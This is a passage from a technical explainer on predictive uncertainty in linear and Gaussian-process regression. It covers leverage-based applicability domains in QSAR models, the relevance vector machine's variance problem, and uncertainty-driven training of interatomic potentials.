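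The warning leverage stops working when the number of descriptors is not small compared with the number of chemicals. A training chemical's leverage is h/(1 + h), where h is the leverage it would have if the modeller left it out of the training set, so it cannot reach 1 unless the fit depends on that chemical entirely. *Structure-Based Prediction and Ranking of PFAS Groundwater Mobility* describes a 44-descriptor model of persistent fluorinated chemicals, for which the warning leverage would be greater than 1. Its developers instead calculated leverage from the 15 highest-ranked descriptors, which gave a cut-off of 0.393. They also required a chemical's average distance to its five nearest training chemicals to be below a limit. A chemical that fails either test gets a warning.

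### More data

The average leverage is p/N, so the average weight variance at the training inputs is σ²p/N. The weight variance at a fixed new input also falls roughly as 1/N if the additional observations come from the same distribution, because the Mahalanobis distance then approaches a constant.

With 10,000 observations of the two correlated inputs instead of 100, the weight variance at (2, −2) would be 0.016, less than the variance at (2, 2) with 100. If the true function is linear, predictions at (2, −2) would be about as good as anywhere else. But the leverage there would still be 27 times the cut-off, because both fall as 1/N. The cut-off therefore flags an input for being unusual, even when the data determine the weights well enough that their uncertainty adds little to the predictive variance.

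Chemists have good reason to want a test of the second kind. The OECD guidance gives the example of aldehydes, whose toxicity follows a simple relationship with their solubility in fat until the molecule has more than ten carbon atoms, when the mechanism changes. Thousands of measurements on short aldehydes would make the slope almost certain but would not improve the predictions for long ones.

The 1/N rule applies to models whose weights the data can determine uniquely. Many different settings of a deep network's weights compute the same function, so the rule is not guaranteed in theory to hold for deep networks. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on increasing amounts of data and measured how much the predictions varied between plausible versions of each network. This epistemic uncertainty, averaged over a fixed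 test set, usually fell as a power of N. The exponent depended on the network, the training procedure and the method of estimating uncertainty.

In one set-up, however, which combined random dropping of units with an optimiser that seeks flat minima, epistemic uncertainty rose with more data. It stayed flat for a pretrained language model fine-tuned on subsets of different sizes, probably because there were few fine-tuning data compared with the pretraining data. When the researchers replaced a network with its linear approximation in the weights, which makes it a Bayesian linear model, the variance approached the 1/N trend.

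### Two models of greenhouse gases

QSAR modellers often display leverage in a Williams plot. Each chemical is a point, with its leverage on the horizontal axis and its standardised residual (the prediction error divided by an estimate of its standard deviation) on the vertical axis. A vertical line marks the warning leverage, and horizontal lines mark the thresholds for large residuals.

The OECD guidance reproduces such a plot for a model of toxicity to the fathead minnow, a small fish, with 86 training chemicals and fat solubility as its only descriptor. The warning leverage is 6/86 = 0.07. Six training chemicals and two of the eight test chemicals have leverages above this value.

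A training chemical with high leverage pulls the fit towards itself, so its residual can be misleadingly small. In least squares, the residual equals (1 − h) times the prediction error for that chemical when the model is fitted without it, where h is the chemical's leverage in the training set. At a leverage of 0.5, the residual is half of that error.

Sgariboldi, Chirico and Papa (2026) used many more chemicals in *QSAR Models for Climate Impact Assessment*. They wanted to predict the global warming potential of chemicals for which nobody has measured it. This quantity compares the warming from a kilogram of a gas with that from a kilogram of carbon dioxide. They first discarded any descriptor whose correlation with another exceeded 0.95, a limit that the two inputs in the worked example would just have met. They also removed ten chemicals that almost every candidate model predicted badly,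 then fitted a least-squares model with four descriptors to the logarithm of the warming potential of 397 chemicals. On 132 test chemicals, the model's average absolute error was 0.36, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 in the warming potential itself.

The warning leverage is 3 × 5/397 = 0.038. Nineteen of the training chemicals exceed it, but only about three would if the descriptors followed a Gaussian distribution, so the training data are far from a single Gaussian. The researchers fitted a second model, also with four descriptors, to radiative efficiency, which measures how strongly a given concentration of a gas traps heat. They counted standardised residuals beyond ±2.5 as large. The table combines training and test chemicals.

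| Model | Outside the leverage domain | Large residuals among them | Inside | Large residuals among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming potential | 22 | 3 (14%) | 507 | 12 (2.4%) |
| Radiative efficiency | 34 | 10 (29%) | 636 | 6 (0.9%) |

In both models, large residuals are much more common outside the domain than inside. The leverage check works well for radiative efficiency, where 0.9% of residuals inside the domain fall beyond ±2.5, no more than the 1.2% or so expected from Gaussian noise alone. For global warming potential, 12 of the 15 large residuals belong to chemicals inside the domain, and leverage alone would not have flagged them.

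The difference arises because the badly predicted chemicals are unusual in different ways. Most chemicals in these datasets contain halogens such as fluorine or chlorine. Several chemicals with poorly predicted radiative efficiency, including propane, benzene and formaldehyde, contain none, so their descriptors are far from the rest. The chemicals with poorly predicted warming potential mostly have descriptors similar to those of strong greenhouse gases but a low measured value. Sgariboldi and colleagues suggest that the four descriptors are not sensitive to the structural details that cause these low values. Chemicals with the same descriptors have the same leverage, even if their warming potentials differ.

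According to the 2007 guidance, simple esters act as narcotics on aquatic animals, but a halogen atom next to the ester's carbonyl group lets the molecule react with large biological molecules, making it much more toxic. If the descriptors do not record the halogen's position, the leverage of such an ester can stay small despite its higher toxicity, which can be dangerous.

### Leverage compared with other measures

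Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, compared leverage with other ways of telling good predictions from bad ones. They used each measure to sort the test cases from the most to the least trustworthy. Then they recorded what share of the list one could accept before the average error passed a threshold. A good measure puts the accurate predictions first and so gets a high share, or coverage. These are some of the results over five datasets:

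| Measure | Average coverage | Range across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of predictions in an ensemble of models | 62.1% | 47.8–74.8% |
| Leverage | 47.9% | 26.7–67.6% |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest training point | 46.1% | 29.6–71.6% |
| Variance of a Gaussian process | 36.2% | 9.3–69.6% |

Leverage came second on this score and had the highest coverage of any measure on Californian house prices. On a second score, based on how far the error departs from its average as the measure increases, leverage tied for sixth of eleven measures, scoring 0.48 against the ensemble's 0.94.

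The comparison somewhat disadvantages leverage. Khurshid and colleagues applied it to decision trees and neural networks as well as linear models, and the leverage of a linear regression has no direct connection with a tree's uncertainty, whereas the ensemble consisted of several versions of the predicting model. The ranking may also differ for molecules, because the data described houses, buildings, shellfish and wine.

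Evidence from chemistry is mixed. In tests of *SIRT2i_Predictor*, a tool for finding drugs that block the enzyme SIRT2, one of the two best models was significantly more accurate when the 24 test compounds outside its leverage domain were excluded. In *Diagnosing the Information Limits of In Vitro Drug Release*, 297 of 300 drug formulations were within the leverage limit, but the models predicted poorly. The researchers attribute this to differences in manufacturing and microstructure that the inputs did not include.

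Similarity to individual training molecules does not guarantee an accurate prediction. *Predicting Micropollutant Removal in Wastewater Treatment Based on Molecular Structure* reports that discarding the 75% of molecules least similar to their nearest training molecule reduced the typical error only from 0.67 to 0.60.

Some chemists have argued that a model with good uncertainty estimates does not need a separate domain of applicability. *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations* (Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson, 2026) disputes this because uncertainty estimates can also fail on unfamiliar molecules. The paper tested random-forest models on molecules that were newer than the training data or structurally different from them. In most cases, a check based on the nearest training molecules separated molecules with more reliable uncertainty estimates from molecules with less reliable ones.

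In a linear model, leverage is a poor check on whether the predictive variance is too small. Under a flat prior, the predictive variance is σ²(1 + leverage), so both depend on the same features and the same assumption of linearity. A check that uses structural information from outside the model is more likely to reveal the problem.

### Gaps inside the ellipsoid

The weight variance is also closely related to a probability density. A Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the training descriptors has log density −D²/2 plus a constant. The weight variance under a flat prior is σ²(1 + D²)/N, so it rises in a straight line as the log density falls. Park and Blei (2024), in *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, give the corresponding result for a model with a Gaussian prior and no intercept. The weight variance is then

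(σ²/N) φ(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(x),  with Σ = (ΦᵀΦ + (σ²/s²)I)/N,

where Σ is the covariance of a Gaussian centred on zero, fitted to the feature vectors and slightly widened by the prior. For the two correlated inputs, this density at (2, 2) is 13% of its peak. At (2, −2) it is about 10⁻²⁹ of the peak.

Park and Blei conclude that the predictive variance is high for inputs that are improbable in the training data. This is true only to the extent that the fitted Gaussian resembles the actual distribution of the inputs. Without an intercept, the Gaussian peaks at the origin even if all the data are elsewhere, as they were for the line forced through the origin.

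An intercept moves the point of lowest leverage to the mean of the data, where there may be no data. Suppose a training set has two families of 50 chemicals each, with descriptor values centred at −5 and 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each family. For a straight line with an intercept, the leverage is 0.020 at the centre of each family and 0.010 at zero, where there are no chemicals. The warning leverage is 0.06, so every value between −11.2 and 11.2 counts as inside the domain.

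If the relationship is a straight line, the low variance in the gap is correct, because two well-measured ends determine the middle. But nobody has checked that it is straight there. A chemical in the gap might belong to a third family with a different mechanism.

According to the OECD guidance, boxes have the same weakness, and the smallest convex region around the training set does not completely solve it. The guidance suggests estimating the density of the training chemicals without assuming a particular shape, which can reveal empty regions but leaves fewer chemicals inside the domain. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) does this by placing a small bump of density on every training point, adding the bumps up, and accepting a new input if the total there exceeds a cut-off. The free software library *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) offers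 11 such checks, including leverage. Researchers modelling forces between atoms have also divided the training data into clusters and measured the distance to each cluster separately.

A linear model can also give high variance in a gap if its features are nonlinear functions of the inputs. The region of low leverage is still an ellipsoid in feature space, but the inputs that map into it need not form a connected region.

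## Curves built from fixed basis functions

Nonlinear features let a linear model fit a curve, but they also change how the weight variance behaves away from the data. Once the observations are in, S_N is a fixed matrix, and only the feature vector in φ(x)ᵀS_Nφ(x) still depends on x. If a and b are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of S_N, then

a|φ(x)|² ≤ φ(x)ᵀS_Nφ(x) ≤ b|φ(x)|²,

where |φ(x)|² is the sum of the squared features. Far from the data, the weight variance therefore grows without limit if the features do, stays bounded if they stay bounded, and falls to zero if they all vanish. Bayes' rule does not guarantee that it grows.

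### Polynomials

A polynomial of degree d has the features 1, x, x², …, xᵈ. Far from zero, xᵈ is much larger than the other features, so the weight variance is approximately x²ᵈ times the posterior variance of the weight on xᵈ. The table gives the weight variance for the earlier measurements at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with noise variance 1 and an independent prior of variance 10 on every weight.

| Degree | x = 2 | x = 10 | x = 20 |
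|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (line) | 0.59 | 10.1 | 39.8 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 673 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 60,400 | 4,030,000 |

At the edge of the data, the three models' variances differ by less than a factor of two. Between x = 10 and x = 20, they rise by factors of about 4, 16 and 64.

These large numbers come mostly from the prior. A cubic with prior variance 10 on each weight has a standard deviation of about 3,200 at x = 10 before any measurements, which few analysts would believe of a real function. The five measurements remove more than 99% of the prior variance there but still leave a standard deviation of 246. So a polynomial's predictive variance does become large far from the data, but its size is a poor guide to the likely error unless the prior on the highest powers was realistic.

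### Gaussian bumps

Another common choice of feature is a bell-shaped bump, exp(−(x − c)²/(2ℓ²)), with centre c and width ℓ. Each weight affects the curve only near the centre of its bump, which makes the fit easy to control. But far from every centre, all the features are close to zero, so uncertainty in the weights adds almost nothing to the predictive variance.

A model has a single bump of width 1 at x = 0, exp(−x²/2), whose weight has prior variance 10. It is fitted to one observation at x = 0 with noise variance 1. The posterior variance of the weight is 1/(1/10 + 1) = 0.909, so uncertainty in the weight contributes 0.909 exp(−x²) to the predictive variance at x. This contribution is 0.909 at the observation and about 0.0001 at x = 3. With the noise variance added, the predictive standard deviation falls from 1.38 at the observation to 1.00 at x = 3, where there is no data.

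This confidence comes from the prior, not the measurement. Before the measurement, the variance of the function at x = 3 was already 10 exp(−9), or 0.0012, so the function was expected to lie within a few hundredths of zero there. An analyst who chose the bump because it fits well near x = 0 may not have meant to assume anything about x = 3.

Adding a constant feature prevents the variance from vanishing far from the bump, where the weight variance then equals the posterior variance of the constant's weight. If that weight also has prior variance 10, the observation at x = 0 reduces its variance to 5.24. The problem is that one further observation at x = 10 reduces the weight variance to 0.84 both there and at x = 1,000, because the curve can vary that far from the bump only by shifting as a whole.

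Adding more bumps only moves the edge of the region they cover. *Finite and infinite basis GPs* (Rasmussen, 2016), a set of lecture notes, presents a five-bump model under the heading "Using finitely many basis functions may be dangerous!" The proposed remedy is to put bumps everywhere, including where there are no training points. This requires infinitely many weights, so it is feasible only if the calculation never has to list them.

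### From features to a covariance function

The function values at any finite number of inputs are weighted sums of the same Gaussian weights, so they are jointly Gaussian. Each has mean zero, and the first section gave the covariance between two of them as φ(x)ᵀS₀φ(x′). In *Regression*, Rasmussen and Williams define a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables of which any finite number are jointly Gaussian, so every Bayesian linear regression is a Gaussian process. Write k(x, x′) for the covariance. The weight variance is then

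k(x, x) − cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹c,

which is the form derived earlier from repeated updates, with c the covariances between x and the training inputs and K those among the training inputs. The features appear only inside k. An analyst can therefore choose k directly, as long as it never implies a negative variance for a weighted sum of function values.

This makes infinitely many bumps manageable. Place bumps of width ℓ along the whole line at a small spacing, and make the prior variance of each weight s² times the spacing, so that the total stays finite as the bumps multiply. In the limit, the sum over bumps becomes an integral over centres:

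k(x, x′) = s² ∫ exp(−(x − c)²/2ℓ²) exp(−(x′ − c)²/2ℓ²) dc.

The two squares in the exponent add up to 2(c − (x + x′)/2)² + (x − x′)²/2. Only the first part contains c, and its integral is a constant, which leaves

k(x, x′) = s²ℓ√π exp(−(x − x′)²/4ℓ²).

This is the squared-exponential covariance function. Rasmussen and Williams give the same derivation, adapted from MacKay, in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), and note that the function's length scale is √2 times the width of the bumps. Since k depends only on the difference x − x′, the prior variance k(x, x) is the same everywhere.

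If the bumps cover only a limited range, the prior variance falls as x approaches and passes the edge. Suppose that bumps of width 1/√2 fill the interval from −5 to 5, scaled so that the prior variance in the middle is 10. The variance is then 5 at x = 5, 0.23 at x = 6 and 0.0003 at x = 7. A finite basis chosen for speed should therefore extend well beyond any input that might need a prediction.

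### One observation, two models

Now compare the single bump with a Gaussian process of covariance 10 exp(−(x − x′)²/2). Both have prior variance 10 at x = 0, and both receive one observation there with noise variance 1. The Gaussian process has weight variance

10 − (10 exp(−x²/2))²/11 = 10 − 9.09 exp(−x²).

("Weight variance" here means the variance of the function value, since nobody needs to write down the weights.)

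| x | Bump, before | Bump, after | Gaussian process, before | Gaussian process, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.909 | 10 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.334 | 10 | 6.66 |
| 2 | 0.183 | 0.017 | 10 | 9.83 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0001 | 10 | 9.999 |

The observation removes 91% of the bump model's variance at every x, because every curve the model allows is a multiple of the same bump, so its height at one point determines its height everywhere. In the Gaussian process, the function's values at x = 0 and x = 3 are nearly independent, so the observation removes only 0.01% of the variance at x = 3.

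Both models, however, predict the same mean at every x, (10/11)y exp(−x²/2), where y is the observed target. Their squared errors are therefore always equal, even though their 95% intervals for a new observation at x = 3 have half-widths of 2.0 and 6.5.

Martino and Read (2020), in *A Joint introduction to Gaussian Processes and Relevance Vector Machines*, show that this holds for any number of observations. Put one bump on each training input and give the weights a prior covariance equal to the inverse of K. The predictive mean is then the same as the Gaussian process's, and the variance is smaller by

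k(x, x) − cᵀK⁻¹c,

the variance that the Gaussian process would still have at x if the observations were free of noise. A model with bumps only on the training inputs leaves out this part, because N exact observations would determine its N weights and hence the whole curve. Martino and Read note that with noise-free data its variance is indeed zero at every input, including those between the observations. They consider the better behaviour of the variance to be the main advantage of Gaussian processes.

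The variance of the Gaussian process also depends on choices that the analyst has to get right. With a length scale of 10 instead of 1, the same observation would leave a variance of 1.69 at x = 3. A variance that levels off can also be much too small. If the true function is 2x, its value at x = 100 is 200, while the Gaussian process predicts roughly zero with a standard deviation of 3.3. The standard deviation is the same at x = 10, so it doesn't show which distant predictions could be further off. Rasmussen and Williams mention that the sum of two covariance functions is a covariance function, so the analyst can add the covariance of a straight line, 10 + 10xx′, which allows for a trend and makes the variance grow with x² again.

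### How far the effect of an observation extends

In 1995, when Williams and colleagues analysed these models, people expected error bars to be narrow near the data and wide elsewhere, but the formula did not make it obvious why or over what distance. Their starting point was the update for a single observation. As the first section showed, one observation brings the weight variance at its own input below σ², however large it was before. Its effect elsewhere depends on the prior covariance. If v is the prior variance at the observed input and ρ is the prior correlation between the function values there and at x, the observation removes the fraction

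ρ² · v/(v + σ²)

of the prior variance at x. When v is much larger than σ², this is nearly ρ², so the width of the dip in variance around an observation is set by the length scale of the prior covariance. For the Gaussian process above, the observation removes 33% of the variance one length scale away and 1.7% two length scales away.

A straight line has no such length scale. With prior variance 10 on the intercept and slope, the function values at x = 10 and x = 100 have a correlation of 0.996, and one measurement at x = 10 removes 99% of the variance at x = 100.

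More data never increase the weight variance, so the variance curve for any single observation is an upper bound on the curve for the full data set. This bound is useful near isolated points, but a different approximation describes the variance better where there are many observations.

### Variance and the density of the inputs

Suppose the features divide the input range into bins, each feature being constant inside its own bin and zero outside. The prediction in a bin is then the average of the targets that fall there, apart from the effect of the prior. With a flat prior and n observations in the bin, the weight variance is σ²/n. If the bin has volume V and the training inputs have density p(x), then n is about N·p(x)·V, so

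weight variance ≈ σ²/(N p(x) V).

The part of the predictive variance that comes from uncertainty in the weights is inversely proportional to the density of the data. Williams and colleagues extended this result to overlapping features. With a flat prior, the predicted mean at x is a weighted sum of the targets, and this part of the variance is σ² times the sum of the squared coefficients. If the coefficients are concentrated on m nearby observations and each is about 1/m, the variance is about σ²/m. Here m is roughly the density of the data times V, the effective volume of the neighbourhood over which the model averages.

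One test of the relation used 1,000 one-dimensional inputs drawn from a mixture of two Gaussians. It compared three linear models, each with 16 basis functions plus a constant. The first used Gaussian bumps, the second S-shaped functions and the third polynomials. In all three, the inverse of the predictive variance due to uncertainty in the weights closely followed the density of the inputs, with its two peaks and the dip between them. A neural network with seven weights, trained on 200 points from a noisy sine curve, gave a similar result.

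Within the range of the data, a polynomial with 16 powers is flexible enough that its predictions depend mainly on nearby targets. Its very rapid growth starts only outside that range. A straight line is too rigid for this, so every observation affects its prediction everywhere. This is why, in the previous section, leverage was lowest in the empty gap between two families of chemicals.

The approximation also fails where data are sparse, because the density at x no longer determines how many observations contribute. Williams and colleagues plotted the coefficients for the bump model and found that they formed a single narrow peak at inputs in dense regions. At inputs in sparse regions, the coefficients were spread widely and oscillated, and the largest sometimes belonged to observations in a dense region some distance away.

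The inverse relation has limited practical value because the weight variance is small compared with the noise variance in the regions where the relation holds. With 17 weights and 1,000 observations, the average weight variance at the training inputs is at most 1.7% of the noise variance, which adds less than 1% to the predictive standard deviation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that noise dominates in these regions. The relation is least reliable in sparse regions, which matter for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

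More recent theory shows that the variance need not be exactly proportional to 1/p(x), even in dense regions. In *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*, Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018) studied models whose covariance depends only on x − x′, in the limit where the penalty on complicated functions goes to zero. If there are d inputs and the functions have s square-integrable derivatives, with s > d/2, the leverage is proportional to p(x)^(d/(2s) − 1). The table shows how much the leverage rises when the density falls by a factor of 100.

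| Inputs (d) | Derivatives (s) | Power of the density | Rise in leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1/2 | 10 times |
| 1 | 2 | −3/4 | 32 times |
| 3 | 2 | −1/4 | 3.2 times |

The rise is less than a hundredfold because V changes too. Where observations are sparse, the model averages over a wider neighbourhood, which partly offsets the lower density. The smoother the functions, the less the neighbourhood widens and the closer the power comes to −1.

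Pauwels and colleagues also studied inputs outside the region where data can occur. For covariance functions that allow fairly rough functions, their result implies that the weight variance at such an input stays above a fixed positive value, no matter how many observations are made inside the region. The model allows functions that are zero throughout the region and nonzero outside it, and no observation inside can rule them out.

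The squared-exponential covariance is too smooth for this guarantee. Knowing one of its functions exactly on a short interval would determine it everywhere, so with enough data in the interval, the variance just outside it also shrinks. Rasmussen and Williams report that the statistician Michael Stein considered this much smoothness unrealistic for many physical processes. He recommended the Matérn family of covariances, which has a parameter for how rough the functions are.

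### An isolated observation

The bound for one observation holds even if the noise varies with x, as long as σ² is the noise variance at the observed input. But the models here use a single σ² everywhere, which is why Williams and colleagues warn about isolated points. If an analyst estimates σ² from the data, the estimate comes almost entirely from the dense regions. The model then applies that estimate to the isolated point and assigns high confidence there from a single measurement.

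In the Gaussian process example, the predictive variance at the observation is 0.909 + 1 = 1.91. If the true noise variance at that input is 9, the correct weight variance is 10 × 9/19 = 4.74 and the predictive variance is 13.7, so the standard deviation should have been 3.7 instead of the stated 1.4. Williams and colleagues suggest letting the noise variance depend on x. They would expect such a model to give much wider error bars, because one point provides little evidence that the noise there is small.

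### The relevance vector machine

The collapse of the variance away from the bumps affected the relevance vector machine, a widely used method described in Tipping's *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine* (2001). The method starts with a constant and a bump on every training input, and gives each weight its own prior variance. It then chooses these variances and σ² to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the observed targets after averaging over the weights. For most bumps the best prior variance is zero, which removes the bump from the model. Tipping called the training inputs whose bumps remain "relevance vectors". There are usually few of them, so predictions are fast.

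An appendix to Tipping's paper compares the relevance vector machine with a Gaussian process whose covariance function has the same bump shape as the basis functions. Far from the data, the Gaussian process has predictive variance σ² plus the prior variance, whereas the relevance vector machine has only σ², ignoring the constant term. Tipping wrote that this "may seem odd" but is consistent with the prior.

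In *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005) advised against using the relevance vector machine when the predictive variance matters. Its bump-shaped basis functions are centred on the training inputs, so under the prior the function is flat away from the data. The predictive variance is therefore small there, and removing basis functions shrinks it further.

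They also showed that features which grow without limit do not solve the problem in practice. Their example used features of the form log(1 + |x − c|²), with one centred on each training input c. By the inequality at the start of this section, the variance must eventually grow, but it grows only as the square of a logarithm. Going from x = 100 to x = 10,000 roughly quadruples it. If the data have determined the sum of the weights well, the variance is still very small after that increase.

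The underlying difficulty is the small number of weights. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela imagine drawing values of the function one at a time from a prior with M features. The first M values can vary considerably, but they determine every later one. A few informative observations can therefore fix the whole function. The problem affects learned features as well as bumps placed by hand. Lorsung (2021), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that Bayesian linear regression on features from a conventionally trained neural network can drastically underestimate the uncertainty where data are scarce.

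### Repairing the variance

Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela's repair leaves the training unchanged and adds one bump at prediction time, centred on the input x that needs a prediction. The new weight has a prior variance equal to the variance of the observed targets. Far from the data, this amounts to assuming that the function varies about as much as the targets do. Choosing the new prior variance by maximising the marginal likelihood, as in training, would usually delete the bump, because a bump far from the data does not help explain the data.

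In the single-bump example, adding a bump at x = 3 with prior variance 10 raises the weight variance there from 0.0001 to 9.997, almost the same as the Gaussian process's 9.999. An extra bump at x = 0 coincides with the existing one and raises the variance there only from 0.909 to 0.952.

They compared the original method, the repaired version and a Gaussian process on Boston house prices and on a simulated robot arm. They scored each method by its squared error and by the average negative logarithm of the predictive density at the true target, which also penalises a variance that is too small or too large. Lower is better for both scores.

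| Data and score | Relevance vector machine | Repaired | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, squared error | 0.138 | 0.135 | 0.092 |
| House prices, negative log density | 0.469 | 0.408 | 0.219 |
| Robot arm, squared error | 0.0043 | 0.0040 | 0.0024 |
| Robot arm, negative log density | −1.22 | −1.33 | −1.74 |

On house prices, the repair significantly improved the density score but not the squared error, so the gain came mainly from better variances. On the robot arm, it improved both. The extra bump also helps to fit the training data, which suggests that the original method had removed too many bumps. The Gaussian process was clearly better than either version. The repair probably helps extrapolation more than these tests show, because the test and training cases came from the same data sets, so few test cases can have been far from all the training points.

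The repair removes most of the speed that made the method attractive. With M relevance vectors and N training points, the original method needs on the order of M operations for a predicted mean and M² for a variance. The repaired version needs about MN for each and must store the whole training set. The robot-arm models had about 252 relevance vectors and 2,000 training points, so a variance takes roughly eight times as much work and a mean about 2,000 times as much. Keeping only the targets at the relevance vectors would avoid this, but the variance would then be too large near training points whose bumps the method had removed. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela present the repair to support their argument and do not recommend it for practical use.

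In *Sensible Priors for Sparse Bayesian Learning*, Quiñonero Candela, Snelson and Williams (2007) proposed a different repair that keeps the model sparse. Rismanchian and Rahimian (2019) outline this repair in *Proposing a Localized Relevance Vector Machine for Pattern Classification*. The method adds a little independent noise to the function, then rescales the prior so that its variance is the same at every input. Rescaling alone is not enough because it turns a single bump into a constant, and one observation at x = 0 would then reduce the variance to 0.909 everywhere. Far from the bumps, the added noise makes up nearly all of the function's variance, so after rescaling the function value there is almost uncorrelated with the observations. In the running example, adding noise of variance 0.1 and rescaling to a prior variance of 10 gives a weight variance of 9.89 at x = 3.

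Rismanchian and Rahimian suggest fitting a separate relevance vector machine to the training points nearest each new input. This brings the bumps closer to inputs that lie within the data. But an input far from all the training data is also far from its nearest neighbours, so the bumps still vanish there. Their experiments measured classification accuracy on 20 data sets and did not test the variance.

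## Machine-learned forces between atoms

An interatomic potential is a function that takes the positions and chemical elements of a group of atoms and returns their energy. The force on each atom is minus the gradient of the energy with respect to that atom's position. A molecular dynamics simulation calculates these forces, uses them to update every atom's position over a short time step (often one femtosecond, 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and repeats this up to millions of times. Scientists use such simulations to predict, for example, the temperature at which an alloy melts.

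Density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation, gives accurate energies and forces but is far too slow to run at every step of a large simulation. Researchers therefore run DFT on a limited number of arrangements of atoms (configurations), fit a regression model to the results, and use the model to calculate the forces during the simulation.

A chemist using a QSAR chooses which chemicals to apply it to, but in a simulation each new configuration depends on the forces the model predicted for the previous one, so the atoms can move away from the training data without anyone choosing to extrapolate. As van der Oord, Sachs and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hyperactive Learning for Data-Driven Interatomic Potentials*, a fitted potential can have deep energy minima, or "holes", in regions where it had no training data. Forces push atoms towards lower energy, so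 a simulation easily falls into a hole. It may then become numerically unstable, which is noticeable, or it may stay trapped and keep producing wrong energies and forces that look normal. The unfamiliar part of a configuration may be only a few atoms around a defect in an otherwise ordinary crystal.

### A potential that is linear in its weights

The atomic cluster expansion (ACE), a family of potentials, fits the theory of the first section exactly. It writes the energy as a sum of contributions from individual atoms. Each contribution is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the positions and elements of the atom's neighbours within a cutoff distance, typically 5 or 6 ångströms (1 Å is 10⁻¹⁰ metres). The functions' values don't change if the whole structure rotates or if two atoms of the same element swap places. Summing the functions over the atoms gives one feature vector φ(x) for the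 configuration, and the energy is φ(x)ᵀw.

The forces are linear in the weights too, because the gradient of φ(x)ᵀw is a weighted sum of the gradients of the features. Each DFT force component is therefore another observation of the same weights and adds a row to the design matrix. A configuration of 32 atoms gives one energy and 96 force components, so fewer than a hundred configurations can determine hundreds of weights.

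Van der Oord and colleagues gave all the weights the same prior variance and used the standard formulas for the posterior and the predictive variance. They did not know the noise variance, so they chose both it and the prior variance by maximising the marginal likelihood. Repeating a DFT calculation gives almost the same answer, so this "noise" is mostly the part of the energy that the features cannot represent. A later section discusses this problem.

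### Simulating on the energy minus the uncertainty

A common way to build a training set is to run a simulation with the current potential and stop when the uncertainty becomes too large. The researcher then runs DFT on the final configuration, adds the result to the training set and refits the potential. This works, but once the potential is reasonably good, a simulation can run for a very long time before it reaches a configuration unlike those in the training set.

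Hyperactive learning shortens the wait. Write u(x) for the predictive standard deviation, so that u(x)² is the weight variance plus σ². The simulation then runs on the modified energy

E(x) − τu(x),

which is lower where the prediction is more uncertain. The force on the atoms becomes −∇E + τ∇u. Since σ² is constant, it has no gradient, and

∇u = ∇(φ(x)ᵀS_Nφ(x)) / 2u(x).

The extra force therefore pushes the atoms in the direction that increases the weight variance fastest, while the ordinary force keeps them from reaching unrealistically high energies. The balance depends on τ, which the method sets automatically so that the extra force is, on average, a chosen fraction of the ordinary one, usually between 5% and 25%.

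Calculating φ(x)ᵀS_Nφ(x) takes about p² multiplications for p features, which is expensive at every step. Van der Oord and colleagues instead draw K sets of weights w₁, …, w_K from the posterior after each refit, and use the average of

(φ(x)ᵀwₖ − φ(x)ᵀm_N)²

over this committee. By the definition of the posterior covariance, the expected value of each term is the weight variance. The committee needs only about Kp multiplications. For a model with 723 features and a committee of 32, that is about 23,000 instead of 523,000. The estimate has a relative standard deviation of √(2/K), or 25% for K = 32, which is accurate enough for steering a simulation.

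The committee also determines when to stop. For each atom i, the method calculates how far the members' forces are from the mean force, on average, and divides this by the size of the mean force plus a small constant. Call the result fᵢ. The simulation stops when

exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) > 0.5

for some atom, where the sum runs over all the atoms. This avoids having to tune a threshold for each material, but it makes the rule relative. In a cell of 32 atoms, one atom's f must exceed that of the others by ln 31, about 3.4, if the others are all equal. If all 32 atoms were equally uncertain, each would have a share of 1/32 and the rule would never stop the simulation, however large the uncertainty was. The rule is best at finding a single atom in an unusual environment.

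### Silicon, an alloy and a polymer

Van der Oord and colleagues first tested the force uncertainty without running any simulations. They took 489 configurations of silicon in its diamond structure from an existing database, fitted a potential to one of them, and repeatedly added the configuration with the largest fᵢ to the training set. The error fell much faster than when they added configurations at random. About 5% of the atomic environments in the database were enough to reproduce the DFT results for several properties of the crystal. The predicted bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression, was 98 gigapascals with 3% of the environments and 84 with 4%, close to the DFT value of 83. Other elastic constants converged more slowly, and one was still 9% too high with 4% of the environments.

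The same kind of selection raised the average error in the Gaussian process study of molecules described earlier, so whether it helps evidently depends on the data and the measure of uncertainty.

The second test was to build a potential for an alloy of aluminium with about 10% silicon by weight. It began with ten small crystal structures, each with 29 aluminium and 3 silicon atoms. Biased simulations of the solid at 800 K, which also changed the cell's shape and swapped atoms of different elements, produced 42 configurations before one ran for 5,000 steps without stopping. Simulations of the liquid at 3,000 K produced another 46. These 88 configurations were enough to predict the alloy's melting temperature accurately, judged against a reference value of 867 K from a thermodynamic database.

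This success also depended on the final fit. Van der Oord and colleagues gave each weight its own prior variance, as in the relevance vector machine, and removed the features that seemed least relevant. They fitted four potentials to the same data from the simulations. The two that kept 295 and 621 features predicted the melting temperature well, but the two that kept 38 and 116 had too few features to do so.

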